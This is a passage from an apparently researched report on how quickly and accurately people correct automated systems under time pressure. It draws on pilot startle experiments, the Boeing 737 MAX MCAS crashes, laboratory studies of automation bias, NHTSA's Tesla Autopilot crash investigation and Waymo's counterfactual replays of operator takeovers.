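Pilots took twice as long to respond when surprised, partly because they had looked away. Their errors are harder to attribute to distraction. Pilots met 46 of a possible 80 criteria when they expected the stall but only 20 when it surprised them, and no pilot did better when surprised. Surprise therefore seems to make people less accurate as well as slower.

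All 20 pilots nevertheless recovered, and they lost on average only about 190 feet more height when surprised. This difference matters little at cruising altitude but could be fatal when approaching to land. The pilots also reported similar anxiety in both conditions, so the experiment provides little evidence about surprise combined with fear for one's life.

Landman and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which Casner and colleagues found that pilots responded more slowly and had trouble applying learned procedures when an emergency came unannounced. But Casner and colleagues did not report checking how surprised the pilots were.

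Both experiments suggest that pilots who know what is coming in training may perform much worse in service. Landman and colleagues (2023) later compared two ways of practising stall recovery. One group of pilots brought about the stalls themselves, while another took over in the middle of a stall and had to recover at once. When a stall then surprised them, the first group lowered the nose less aggressively but felt more time pressure.

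### Four seconds in the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft designers have to assume a pilot response time when they judge how dangerous a fault is. According to BNN Bloomberg, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assumed in its guidance that pilots need one second to recognise an emergency and three more to react. Assuming lognormal response times, about half of the surprised pilots in Landman's experiment needed more than four seconds, compared with 4 per cent of those who expected the stall.

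The assumption mattered for the Boeing 737 MAX. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the stabiliser to lower the nose. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

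MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second. Bellamy (2019) reports the assumption that a false activation would move it only a little over 1 degree before the pilot responded. On the two flights that crashed, the first activations lasted 10 and 9 seconds. At the same rate, they would have moved the stabiliser about 2.7 and 2.4 degrees, more than twice as far as assumed.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, found no studies to support the four-second guidance. BNN Bloomberg reports that the panel also cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected an emergency. The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to a false activation in a simulator, and had called the condition "catastrophic". According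 to CBS News, the result dates from 2012 and appeared in six internal reports, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. Boeing later acknowledged that its assumptions about response time had been wrong. One pilot's time cannot establish how fast pilots respond in general, but a test pilot should be better prepared than most.

### Several alarms from one fault

In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board examined how Boeing had tested pilots' responses. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, correct it at once and follow the memorised procedure if it continued. On this basis it rated the hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

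To check the rating, Boeing moved the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would. Pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column get heavier and watched the nose drop. The test did not reproduce the underlying fault, a false angle-of-attack reading. That fault also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Pilots are trained to respond to a stall warning by lowering the nose, but MCAS was already lowering it too far. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots.

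The NTSB compared three flights, using preliminary accident reports. Two were on the same Lion Air aircraft with the same faulty readings. On the earlier flight, the crew countered several automatic trim inputs, realised that the aircraft was trimming itself and used two cutout switches to disconnect the trim motor. The captain switched it back on, saw the problem return and disconnected it again. The crew then trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. On the next flight, in October 2018, a different crew faced more than 20 automatic trim inputs in six minutes. They countered each one with the switches on the control wheel, but not fully towards the end, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

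The Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019 killed 157 people. The captain first used the trim switches about 12 seconds after the stabiliser began to move, three times the assumed response time. After MCAS activated a second time, the crew apparently used the cutout switches, as the procedure required, but the nose was already trimmed too far down and they had to keep pulling on the column. The trim motor appears from the flight data to have been reconnected about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then lowered the nose again.

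The Lion Air crew that crashed repeatedly and successfully countered MCAS, as a log of their overrides would show, but each correction lasted only until MCAS acted again. The cutout switches would have stopped it. The crew had minutes to find them, but had to do so while they kept correcting the trim and dealt with alarms that suggested other problems. Slow reactions alone therefore do not explain the crash, and a test that measures only the delay before a pilot's first correction would miss this kind of failure.

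After using the cutout switches, the crew still had to trim by hand. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) notes that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force needed to turn the trim wheel. The panel also found that the FAA had received only a summary of Boeing's hazard assessment, without the detailed assumptions, and too late to influence the design.

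The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider all the alerts that might accompany a fault, and to develop sound methods of testing assumptions about pilots. In its review before the aircraft returned to service, the FAA (2022) listed three safety issues with MCAS: its reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its authority over the trim. Fixing these makes safety depend less on a fast and correct response from the crew. According to *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), by the manufacturers' association GAMA, there was still no guidance on how to validate assumptions about crew behaviour in hazard assessments, although a US law had ordered an expert review of assumed response times.

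### Instructions to the pilot and automatic recovery

Airliners also carry a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. On most airliners, the pilot has to fly the manoeuvre. The system's calculations allow pilots about five seconds to start. A pilot who climbs at 1,500 feet per minute gains 25 feet every second, so starting five seconds late reduces separation by about 125 feet.

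Late compliance still helps, but a manoeuvre in the wrong direction can be worse than none. Over Überlingen in southern Germany in 2002, the collision-avoidance system issued a climb instruction to the crew of a Russian airliner and a descent instruction to the crew of a cargo aircraft. The Russian crew had seconds to choose, and they obeyed an air traffic controller who had told them to descend. The cargo crew followed the system and also descended, and the collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft. Pilots now have a rule to follow the system if it contradicts the controller, so they don't have to choose between them.

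The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in American F-16 and F-35 fighters compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain and warns the pilot when a crash is imminent. If the pilot does not respond, perhaps because he is distracted, overloaded or unconscious, the system flies the recovery itself and then returns control.

An automatic system can also wait longer before it acts. Suppose a fighter dives at 45 degrees at 250 metres per second and pulls out in an arc with an acceleration of 40 m/s², about four times that of gravity. The pull-out takes about 460 m of height, so an automatic recovery can start just above that. A pilot who needs 2 seconds to respond, like those who expected the stall in Landman's experiment, must get the warning at about 810 m. One who needs 4.1 seconds, like the surprised pilots, needs it at about 1,180 m. Fighter pilots often dive low on purpose,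 and a warning this early would interrupt many dives they have under control. If they learned to ignore it, they might also ignore it when they needed to pull out.

Automatic protection can also be dangerous. Like the ground-collision system, MCAS acted without waiting for the pilot, but it responded to a false reading from one sensor and repeated its commands, and the crew had to work out how to stop it. The ground-collision system can also err if its position or terrain data are wrong, but it intervenes briefly and at the last moment.

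## Laboratory studies of human correction under time pressure, uncertainty and high stakes

Drivers and pilots intervene by moving controls, but in many other jobs the machine only makes a recommendation, and a person intervenes by overruling it. A border officer can let a traveller through after a face-recognition system reports a mismatch, and an airport screener can open a bag that the software has cleared. These decisions are easy to study in a laboratory because experimenters know the right answer to every item and decide when the machine will be wrong. They can therefore count how often people correct bad advice and how often they overrule good advice.

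Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Anchoring is one reason to expect more of it under time pressure. People start from the first answer they see and adjust it as they think. If they have to stop early, they stay close to that first answer, which is the machine's if they saw it before forming their own.

The override rate alone cannot show whether this has happened. People in a hurry may defer to the machine more often when they disagree with it, which lowers the rate. They may also notice less and judge worse, so that they disagree with it more often and for worse reasons, which raises the rate. Both changes make human correction less useful, but their effects on the override rate can cancel out.

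### Following the machine when time is short

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), people looked for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of a diagnostic aid. The researchers varied the time available and the aid's reliability. People followed the aid more when they were rushed, which improved performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened performance when it was not.

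*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) describes an earlier experiment by Rice and Keller (2009). Operators with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while operators in a hurry followed its advice and did as well as the aid or better. The 2013 experiment also varied how hard the targets were to find. Time pressure helped less when they were easy to find, presumably because people who can see the target themselves have little to gain from advice.

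People can ask a machine for help without accepting its answer. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues analysed data from 16 people, mostly MIT students, who had five minutes to assign missiles to missions. In the high-pressure version, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to replan. Participants could ask the software for a plan at any time. Its plans always met the fixed requirements, such as warhead type, but were usually not the best possible.

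The odds of calling on the software were twice as high under time pressure (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 3.4). Participants in the high-pressure version had to make a second plan, and the extra calls may also have come from that added work. The sequence of steps that participants used to solve the problem did not change significantly, though an experiment with 16 people could easily miss a change. The best performer in the high-pressure version generated a plan with the software and then improved it by reassigning a pair of missiles. Several others said afterwards that they should have used the software but had been under too much pressure to think of it. The experiment could not measure how often people correct a faulty plan, because the software's plans never broke a fixed requirement.

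Time pressure does not always make people rely more on the machine. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had 45 people search X-ray images for guns and knives by uncovering one small area at a time with the mouse. Participants had either 5 or 10 seconds per bag. In half of the trials they also saw the verdict of software that was right 85 per cent of the time and gave far more false alarms than misses. Accuracy fell from 90 per cent with 10 seconds to 84 per cent with 5, but the researchers found no evidence that hurried participants depended more on the software. They suggest that earlier experimenters had applied much stronger time pressure. Their participants were also slightly more accurate without the software, at 88 per cent against 86, so they had little reason to follow it. (The experiment counted a missing answer as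 "no threat", so some of the missed weapons may have been late answers and not wrong ones.)

Hurried people sometimes fail to follow correct and conspicuous advice. Usai, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Participants' Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off Behavior in High-Stress Situations in Simulator Studies*, describe eight drivers who had to take over from an automated car behind a broken-down vehicle. The display marked the busy left lane with a red wall and the free right lane with a green arrow. Three of the eight steered left and crashed. They may not have registered the cues, which vanished as soon as a driver took over.

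### Whether people answer before they see the advice

If people defer because of anchoring, their decisions should depend on whether they see the machine's answer before or after forming their own. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), using puzzles in which participants played doctors treating sick aliens. Each puzzle listed the alien's symptoms and a set of rules for choosing a medicine. One medicine was best, another was correct but second-best, and the rest were wrong. The simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, the second-best 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. With half marks for second-best, it scored 70 per cent.

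In the larger of the two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either without a timer or with a clock that counted down a recommended 60 seconds per alien. They could take longer, but the numbers then turned red. Some participants got no advice, some saw advice alongside the puzzle, some answered first and could revise after seeing the advice, and the rest got a random mixture of these.

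| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Followed flawed advice, advice shown first | 41% | 59% |
| Followed flawed advice, own answer first | 36% | 44% |
| Time per puzzle, advice shown first | 76 s | 41 s |
| Time per puzzle, own answer first | 79 s | 55 s |
| Score, advice shown first | 77% | 74% |
| Score, own answer first | 79% | 76% |
| Score without advice | 66% | 51% |

Under time pressure, people who saw the advice from the start followed flawed advice (which here includes the second-best medicines) significantly more often. The increase was smaller for those who had to give their own answer first, but they also took a third longer per puzzle than the first group, time that someone with a few seconds to act may not have.

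Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, studied only people who answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, and separated the time for the first answer from the time for reconsidering it. According to Swaroop and colleagues, shortening the first period did not consistently change how much people relied on the AI, while shortening the second usually made them rely on it less. People tended to keep their original answers, but those with more time for the final decision were more likely to switch to the AI's suggestion.

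Time pressure therefore seems to favour whichever answer comes first. A short deadline makes people less likely to correct the machine's mistakes if it answers first, or their own mistakes if they answer first and have little time to revise at the end. A designer could raise or lower the override rate just by changing the order, without making the person or the machine more accurate.

In two luggage-screening experiments reported in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) also varied whether the software gave its advice before or after participants inspected each X-ray themselves. Participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds per X-ray. When the advice came first, the shorter time made them less accurate with or without the software. When it came afterwards, the shorter time reduced accuracy only for those working without the software. Time pressure did not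 improve overall performance in either experiment, and people using the software mostly did worse than the software would have alone.

The effects of time pressure can also outlast the deadline. In their smaller experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute shifts with and without a timer. After a timed shift, participants kept working fast in the untimed one. Similarly, an officer who has just cleared a long queue may keep checking at the same speed once the hall is quiet, and someone who observed only the quiet period would not see the time pressure that caused it.

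### An override rate that hides the change

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) provides the best evidence for separating deference from accuracy. In the study, 129 people saw pairs of face photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judged whether both showed the same person. They answered after the photographs had disappeared, saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system, and then gave a final answer. They knew that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

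Participants' first answers were right about 68 per cent of the time after 10 seconds of viewing and 63 per cent after 2 seconds. They then changed their answer in 14.8 per cent of cases after 10 seconds and 17.7 per cent after 2. Hua and colleagues point out that the less accurate first answers explain part of this increase, because people who are wrong more often also disagree more often with an accurate machine. A rough correction for this, using their published figures, suggests that participants gave way to the machine in about 45 per cent of disagreements after 10 seconds and about 50 per cent after 2.

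Participants overruled the machine in about 18 per cent of cases at both viewing times. The override rate therefore showed no effect of time pressure, although participants were less accurate and slightly more willing to defer to the machine when they had less time.

In the same data, across all viewing times, participants overruled the system in about 17 per cent of the cases where it was right and corrected it in a little over a quarter of the cases where it was wrong. Because the system was rarely wrong, they overturned about seven correct verdicts for every error they corrected. Their involvement would reduce the expected harm only if letting a machine error through did more than seven times as much harm as a false override. This is conceivable at a border, where a false override may mean a few minutes of extra questions for an honest traveller. But it can also mean admitting an impostor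 whom the system had caught.

Hua and colleagues predicted that hurried people would accept more of the machine's errors. The effect was not statistically significant, but each person saw only two machine errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed it. When the system was wrong and people had first answered correctly, they abandoned their answer about 31 per cent of the time with 10 seconds of viewing and 44 per cent with 2 seconds. An earlier experiment by the same researchers also produced no significant effects, but its face pairs turned out to be too easy.

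### When giving way is the better choice

Participants in the face-matching experiment scored 79 per cent, but would have scored 92 per cent by always accepting the system's verdict. When their first answer differed from the system's, they were right only about one time in ten, so nearly all of them should have accepted its answer more often. Douer and Meyer's quality inspectors, who had 30 seconds per item, also deferred too little. On this evidence, deferring to the system under time pressure often improves results, so "bias" is a poor word for it.

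In a yes-or-no decision, one of the two parties must be right when they disagree. Suppose the person is right with probability h and the machine with probability m, and their errors are independent. The chance that the person is the one who is right is then

h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + m(1 − h)]

When a person and a machine disagree, the person is more likely to be right only if they are more accurate than the machine. In the 2021 luggage experiment, the software was right 85 per cent of the time, while people were right about 90 per cent of the time with 10 seconds to look and 84 per cent with 5. The formula gives them a 62 per cent chance of being right in a disagreement with 10 seconds and 48 per cent with 5. They should therefore have trusted themselves when they had 10 seconds, but with 5 it made almost no difference whether they trusted themselves or the software. The same software was more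 useful to people who had less time.

The table compares people, machines and the two together.

| Experiment | Time | People alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice shown first | No timer | 66% | 70% | 77% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice shown first | Timer | 51% | 70% | 74% |
| Hua and colleagues | 10 s | 68% | 92% | 80% |
| Hua and colleagues | 2 s | 63% | 92% | 78% |
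| Rieger and colleagues | 5 s and 10 s combined | 88% | 85% | 86% |

In both experiments whose results can be split by time pressure, people lost less accuracy under pressure when they had the machine's help. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support in a Visual Search Task*, also found that a reliable aid offset the harm from time pressure in a medical search task, although people searched the images less.

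People with advice did better than both the machine and people without advice only in the alien puzzles. Their advantage over the machine was 7 points without a timer and 4 points with one, though this 3-point difference is within the margin of error. They probably succeeded because the advice was easy to check. It came with an explanation, which participants could compare with the rules on the screen faster than they could solve the puzzle themselves. Participants in the face-matching experiment saw only the word "same" or "different" after the photographs had disappeared, so they could only weigh their own confidence against the system's record.

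Some people corrected the AI much better than others. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two halves by how often they followed flawed advice. The half who followed it less did better than both the AI and people without advice, with and without a timer, while the other half did not. This is partly true by definition, since people who reject bad advice avoid its errors. But the researchers could also predict from the first ten minutes who would follow flawed advice in the last ten, so the difference was fairly stable. It was only weakly related to the personality traits they measured.

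Speed can also justify some deference. At their average speeds, hurried participants who saw the advice first would get through about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes, compared with 16 for those without a timer. If more patients are waiting than a doctor can see, treating almost twice as many may well be worthwhile even if accuracy falls by 3 points.

However, a person who always defers to the machine cannot correct its errors. If the machine becomes less reliable, perhaps because the light changes or someone learns to fool it, deferring causes errors, as it did for the rushed participants with an unreliable aid in the experiment by Rice and colleagues. Average accuracy in a laboratory where the machine's error rate is fixed does not reflect the benefit of noticing such a change.

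### Errors that are hard to see

People can correct a machine's mistake only if they can recognize it. For this reason, Swaroop and colleagues included second-best medicines among the recommendations. A participant who checked one of these would find that it did treat the alien, and might stop there. They had to look for a better medicine to see that it was the wrong choice, which took nearly as much work as solving the puzzle.

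The researchers also made some puzzles harder without making them look harder. Under time pressure, participants who tended to follow flawed advice scored 55 per cent on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first, and 70 per cent when they had to answer first. On easy puzzles the order made little difference to their accuracy. This comparison is exploratory and covers only the participants who got a mixture of advice types. It suggests slowing people down where the machine is likely to be wrong and letting them hurry elsewhere, which requires somebody to know in advance which cases are hard.

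In the face-matching experiment, people did worst on the pairs that the system got wrong. Their first answers on these pairs were right a little under half the time, compared with about two thirds of the time on the others. The real system behind the experiment had classified every pair correctly, so the experimenters created the errors by reversing its verdict on the six pairs where its decision had been closest. When the same cases are difficult for people and machines, a second opinion from a person adds less than their separate error rates would suggest.

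When people make the same mistake as the machine, there is also no disagreement to alert them. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), on AI advice for pathologists, calls this false confirmation and warns that time pressure may increase it. In the face-matching experiment, participants' confidence was much more likely to rise when the system agreed with them, and the system agreed with their first answer on more than half of its errors.

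Participants saw only the verdict, which also left out useful information. The system scored each pair for similarity, and the six reversed pairs had scores near the cut-off between "same" and "different". If participants had seen the scores, they could have known which verdicts to check more carefully. A score can also mislead people if it is far from the cut-off but the verdict is wrong, because they then spend their limited time checking the wrong cases.

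Showing people more of a machine's reasoning does not remove the effect of a deadline. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft had participants accept or reject a machine's advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Participants used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25, and according to a later paper by Salatino and colleagues, they caught fewer of its errors. When the machine showed more of its reasoning, participants made better decisions at both deadlines, but time pressure did as much harm as before. They still had to read and absorb the explanation, and a language model that justifies its advice in several paragraphs would presumably take up even more of their time.

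### Raising the stakes

High stakes can make people more careful. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, used a similar vehicle task in which some decisions put more of the participants' payment at risk. Participants could pay to check the machine's advice with a calculator. When more money was at risk, they checked more often and were more likely to reject wrong advice. They also reported a higher workload and, unless the machine explained more of its reasoning, took longer to decide.

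This care takes time, which people in an emergency may not have. Loft and colleagues' results suggest that people correct more errors when the stakes are high, while Tatasciore and Loft's suggest that they correct fewer when time is short. Neither experiment shows which effect is stronger when both conditions hold. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) combined financial incentives with time limits and found complex interactions instead of one consistent effect on how people took advice.

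*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 36 military cadets and officers in Brussels. They played drone operators who had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without a recommendation from an AI. In some scenarios the right choice was clear. In others, attacking would put civilians or infrastructure at risk, while holding back would put allied troops at risk.

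Participants attacked in 96 per cent of the scenarios that clearly justified it, 2 per cent of those that clearly did not and 60 per cent of the dilemmas. Salatino and colleagues report no significant effect of the deadline or the AI on these rates. The AI may still have influenced individual decisions, because an unchanged average can hide people who switched in opposite directions, and the paper does not report how often participants followed the advice. The dilemmas had no agreed right answer, so the study could not show whether overriding the AI improved a decision.

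Participants felt slightly less responsible when the AI advised them, rating their responsibility at 69 on average instead of 75 on a scale from −100 to 100. The shorter deadline lowered the rating from 73 to 71. Salatino and colleagues see this as support for the idea that time pressure may lead to overreliance. But people can feel less responsible and still make the same decisions, as the attack rates show on average.

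The stakes in all these experiments were small or imaginary. The best performer in each group won $3 in the task of treating fictional aliens, the best performer in the missile-planning task won a $60 gift certificate, and the drone strikes were simulated. Experimenters can make some decisions matter more to participants than others, but they cannot reproduce the fear of killing somebody or the prospect of an inquiry.

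None of these experiments varied time, uncertainty and stakes together. Rice and colleagues varied time and the machine's reliability, the 2013 experiment varied time and difficulty, and Loft and colleagues left out deadlines. Combining all three would take a great deal of data, because an accurate machine makes few errors for people to correct. With two levels of each variable, there would be eight conditions. If the machine were right 92.3 per cent of the time, researchers would need about 290 machine errors in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the correction rate from 30 to 20 per cent between two conditions. That is roughly 30,000 decisions in total, three times as many as in the face-matching experiment. Showing that the effect of a deadline depends on the stakes would take even more.

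## Road records: crashes, replays and remote assistance

Experimenters decide how much warning a driver gets in a simulator, but after a crash on a real road, investigators have to work it out from video and vehicle logs. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), did this for crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines a cruise control that adapts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane.

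NHTSA reviewed 956 Tesla crashes reported up to August 2023 before closing its Autopilot investigation (*Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024). It excluded 489, mostly because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. In 145, the car lost traction on a slippery road, and in 111, the driver had apparently switched off the automated steering by accident.

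### Hazards in plain view

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard before the impact. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives these results:

| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 s | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 s | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 s | 8 | 7% |

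In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to respond, while drivers in experiments take over in 2.72 seconds on average. Few drivers used that time. NHTSA could establish the driver's response in 135 incidents. In 82 per cent of them the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, and in 78 per cent the driver steered that late or not at all.

The 82 per cent includes both drivers who did nothing and drivers who reduced the damage. Late braking may have made some of these crashes much less severe, as in the earlier example, but the published figures do not show how many.

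### Steering switched off by accident

In 55 of the crashes that NHTSA examined most closely, the driver's own intervention seems to have led to the crash. The driver turned the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer, but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering and drifted out of its lane. In 43 of the 55 cases, it crashed less than five seconds later.

A log would record each of these as a human override, although the driver probably did not know they had overridden anything. The steady speed suggested that the automation was still working. The Interflug pilots similarly did not notice when their autopilot disconnected.

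NHTSA blamed a combination of inattentive drivers and Tesla's design. Autosteer resisted manual steering and then switched itself off. The agency tested other manufacturers' systems, which suspended lane centring while the driver steered and resumed it afterwards, so a small correction did not leave the car without steering.

### After the recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to change their software. The update enlarged the warnings on some models, tightened some of the attention checks and suspended drivers from Autopilot for a week if they repeatedly ignored them. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) also describes a new setting that cancels cruise control when the driver accidentally overrides the steering. The car then slows noticeably, so the driver can tell that something has changed. But Tesla left this setting off on cars already on the road unless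 the owner chose it.

NHTSA opened a follow-up query in April 2024, the day it closed the original investigation. It had found 20 crashes of the same three kinds in cars that already had the new software. Its test centre also found no difference in when the warnings began if the cabin camera was covered.

In the year to August 2023, NHTSA counted 216 such crashes, or 18 a month. It counted 20 in roughly four months after the recall, or about 5 a month, but that count was preliminary and left out cars that did not yet have the update. NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage of cars with and without the update, which it would need to compare crash rates.

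By January 2026 Tesla had updated the software in almost 99 per cent of the cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but this does not show that drivers now respond sooner. NHTSA is separately investigating Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving system. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that in March 2026 the agency moved this investigation, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles, to the stage that typically precedes a recall.

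### Seeing the hazard and taking the blame

NHTSA concluded that the drivers who crashed were not engaged enough, even though they had satisfied Tesla's attention checks. Many probably were not looking at the road, but others may have watched the obstacle and expected the car to stop, as 21 people did on the test track near Gothenburg. Records of late braking don't show which of these happened, and a stricter attention check would help only the drivers who were not looking.

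A driver may not recognise a hazard as soon as it comes into view. At 30 m/s, a stationary truck that is visible for ten seconds first appears 300 m away, where it may look much like a moving one. Autopilot normally brakes for traffic ahead, so the driver can tell that it has not detected the truck only when the car fails to slow down. By then, much of the ten seconds has gone. The time the truck was visible is therefore an upper limit on the time the driver could have used.

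The public makes little allowance for this when assigning blame. In an online experiment reported in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) gave 250 people short stories in which a car suddenly told its driver to take over, and the driver failed to do so and crashed. Depending on the story, the driver had been attentive, had chosen to use the entertainment system or had drifted into thoughts about dinner or a holiday.

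Participants understood that distracted drivers were less aware of the situation and less able to take over. Yet they held the driver most responsible, rating the driver about 56 points out of 100 above the manufacturer and 65 above the car. They blamed distracted drivers about 10 points more than attentive ones, and whether the distraction was deliberate made no significant difference.

One could defend these judgements by arguing that people who supervise a car have a duty to stay alert. That argument is weaker when the driver's mind wanders, because attention soon fades when little happens. Unlike the participants, NHTSA treated foreseeable misuse as a reason to change the car's controls.

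### Successful takeovers

When a driver intervenes in time, there is no crash to investigate, so the Autopilot files cannot show how often drivers succeed or whether more time helps them. Hazards were visible for ten seconds or more in 19 crashes and for less than two seconds in only 8, but drivers may still cope better with longer warnings, because they may have met far more of the long-visible hazards. For example, if they had met 100,000 of the long-visible hazards and 100 of the sudden ones, they would have failed in about 0.02 per cent of the first group and 8 per cent of the second.

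Crash data also probably omit partial successes, such as when a driver brakes late but hard enough to keep the airbags from firing. Tesla mostly receives data about crashes in which an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or a similar device fired, and NHTSA found that airbags fire in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police. Leaving out partial successes makes drivers as a group look more passive than they are.

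Records of disengagements, in which the driver or the system switches the automation off, include successful takeovers but also many other events. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 Tesla users recruited through online communities. Many switched the automation off because they expected it to fail or because it braked harshly. Others did so because a passenger was uncomfortable, because the car's behaviour embarrassed them in front of other drivers or because they enjoyed driving. The automation also disengaged itself when it detected an inattentive driver. A high disengagement rate may therefore mean that the car is dangerous, that the passengers are nervous or that the driver enjoys driving.

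### Replaying a takeover

An analyst can find the disengagements that mattered through counterfactual replay, which simulates what would have happened if the human had not intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to test cars from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. The cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator in the driver's seat.

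The analysts start the replay at the takeover. They give the driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration at that moment, along with the recorded sensor data, and simulate where it would have driven. They use the software version the car was running at the time, since a later version may have learned from the same event.

They then compare the simulated path with the recorded paths of everyone else on the road. If the paths never overlap, they count no collision. An overlap shows only that a collision was possible, because the other people were responding to what the operator did. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that starts to slow for a pedestrian on the pavement. The operator sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and keeps going. In the replay the car slows down and the vehicle behind hits it, because that vehicle follows its recorded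 path, on which it had no need to brake.

In these cases the analysts discard the recorded path and model how a person would have reacted, given a response time and limits on braking and swerving. If the vehicles still touch, the analysts estimate severity from impact speed, angle and what the car hit.

According to the replays, operators' takeovers prevented 27 contacts. The cars had 20 actual contacts, one of them during a further 65,000 miles without an operator. In two of the 20, the operator had taken over and made the impact less severe. Schwall and colleagues use the simulated outcome for these two, so they report 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. None of the 47 would have been likely to cause severe injuries. Five of the eight most serious were simulated.

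On these figures, the operators prevented more than half of all contacts, or about one every 226,000 miles. A complete estimate would also subtract any contacts that the takeovers caused, but the published totals do not list these separately. More than 99.9 per cent of disengagements led to no contact in the replay, so there must have been at least 27,000 disengagements. An analyst who counted each one as a prevented collision would overstate the operators' effect about a thousandfold.

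The operators were also unusually good at the job. Waymo chose people with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving and monitored them for drowsiness, and Schwall and colleagues warn against expecting the public to do as well. The replays also cannot show how well the operators prevented serious injuries, because even with no such injuries in 6.1 million miles, the true rate could be as high as one every two million miles.

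### What the other driver would have done

The results of a replay depend heavily on what the analysts assume about other people. In one of Waymo's events, a car came the wrong way down the road late at night. In the replay, the Waymo stopped in its lane and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver was impaired or tired and would have kept going. If they had assumed the driver would brake or swerve, the replay might have shown no contact.

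Small differences in response time can also determine whether cars collide. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s brakes to a stop, and another car, following 20 m behind at the same speed, can brake equally hard. The following driver avoids a collision by responding within 1.33 seconds. In a model that gives every driver a response time of 1.2 seconds, there is no collision. But if response times are lognormally distributed with a median of 1.2 seconds and a sigma of 0.4, about 40 per cent of drivers would hit the car in front.

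Waymo's published results come from models that give one response to each situation. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of their simulated collisions might not have happened and that a distracted driver might have caused others that the simulations missed. They suggest assigning probabilities to the outcomes instead. Few disengagements led to contact in the replays, so if even one in a thousand of the apparently harmless ones would have ended in a collision with an inattentive driver, the operators prevented about twice as many contacts as the replays show. Outsiders cannot easily check these results, because Waymo's models of human behaviour are proprietary.

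The simulations cover only the few seconds after the takeover, which limits the guesswork. They leave out second impacts, such as a car bouncing off one vehicle into another. In US crash data for similar roads, a second impact is rarely worse than the first, so this omission probably matters less than the assumptions about other drivers.

### Cars with nobody at the wheel

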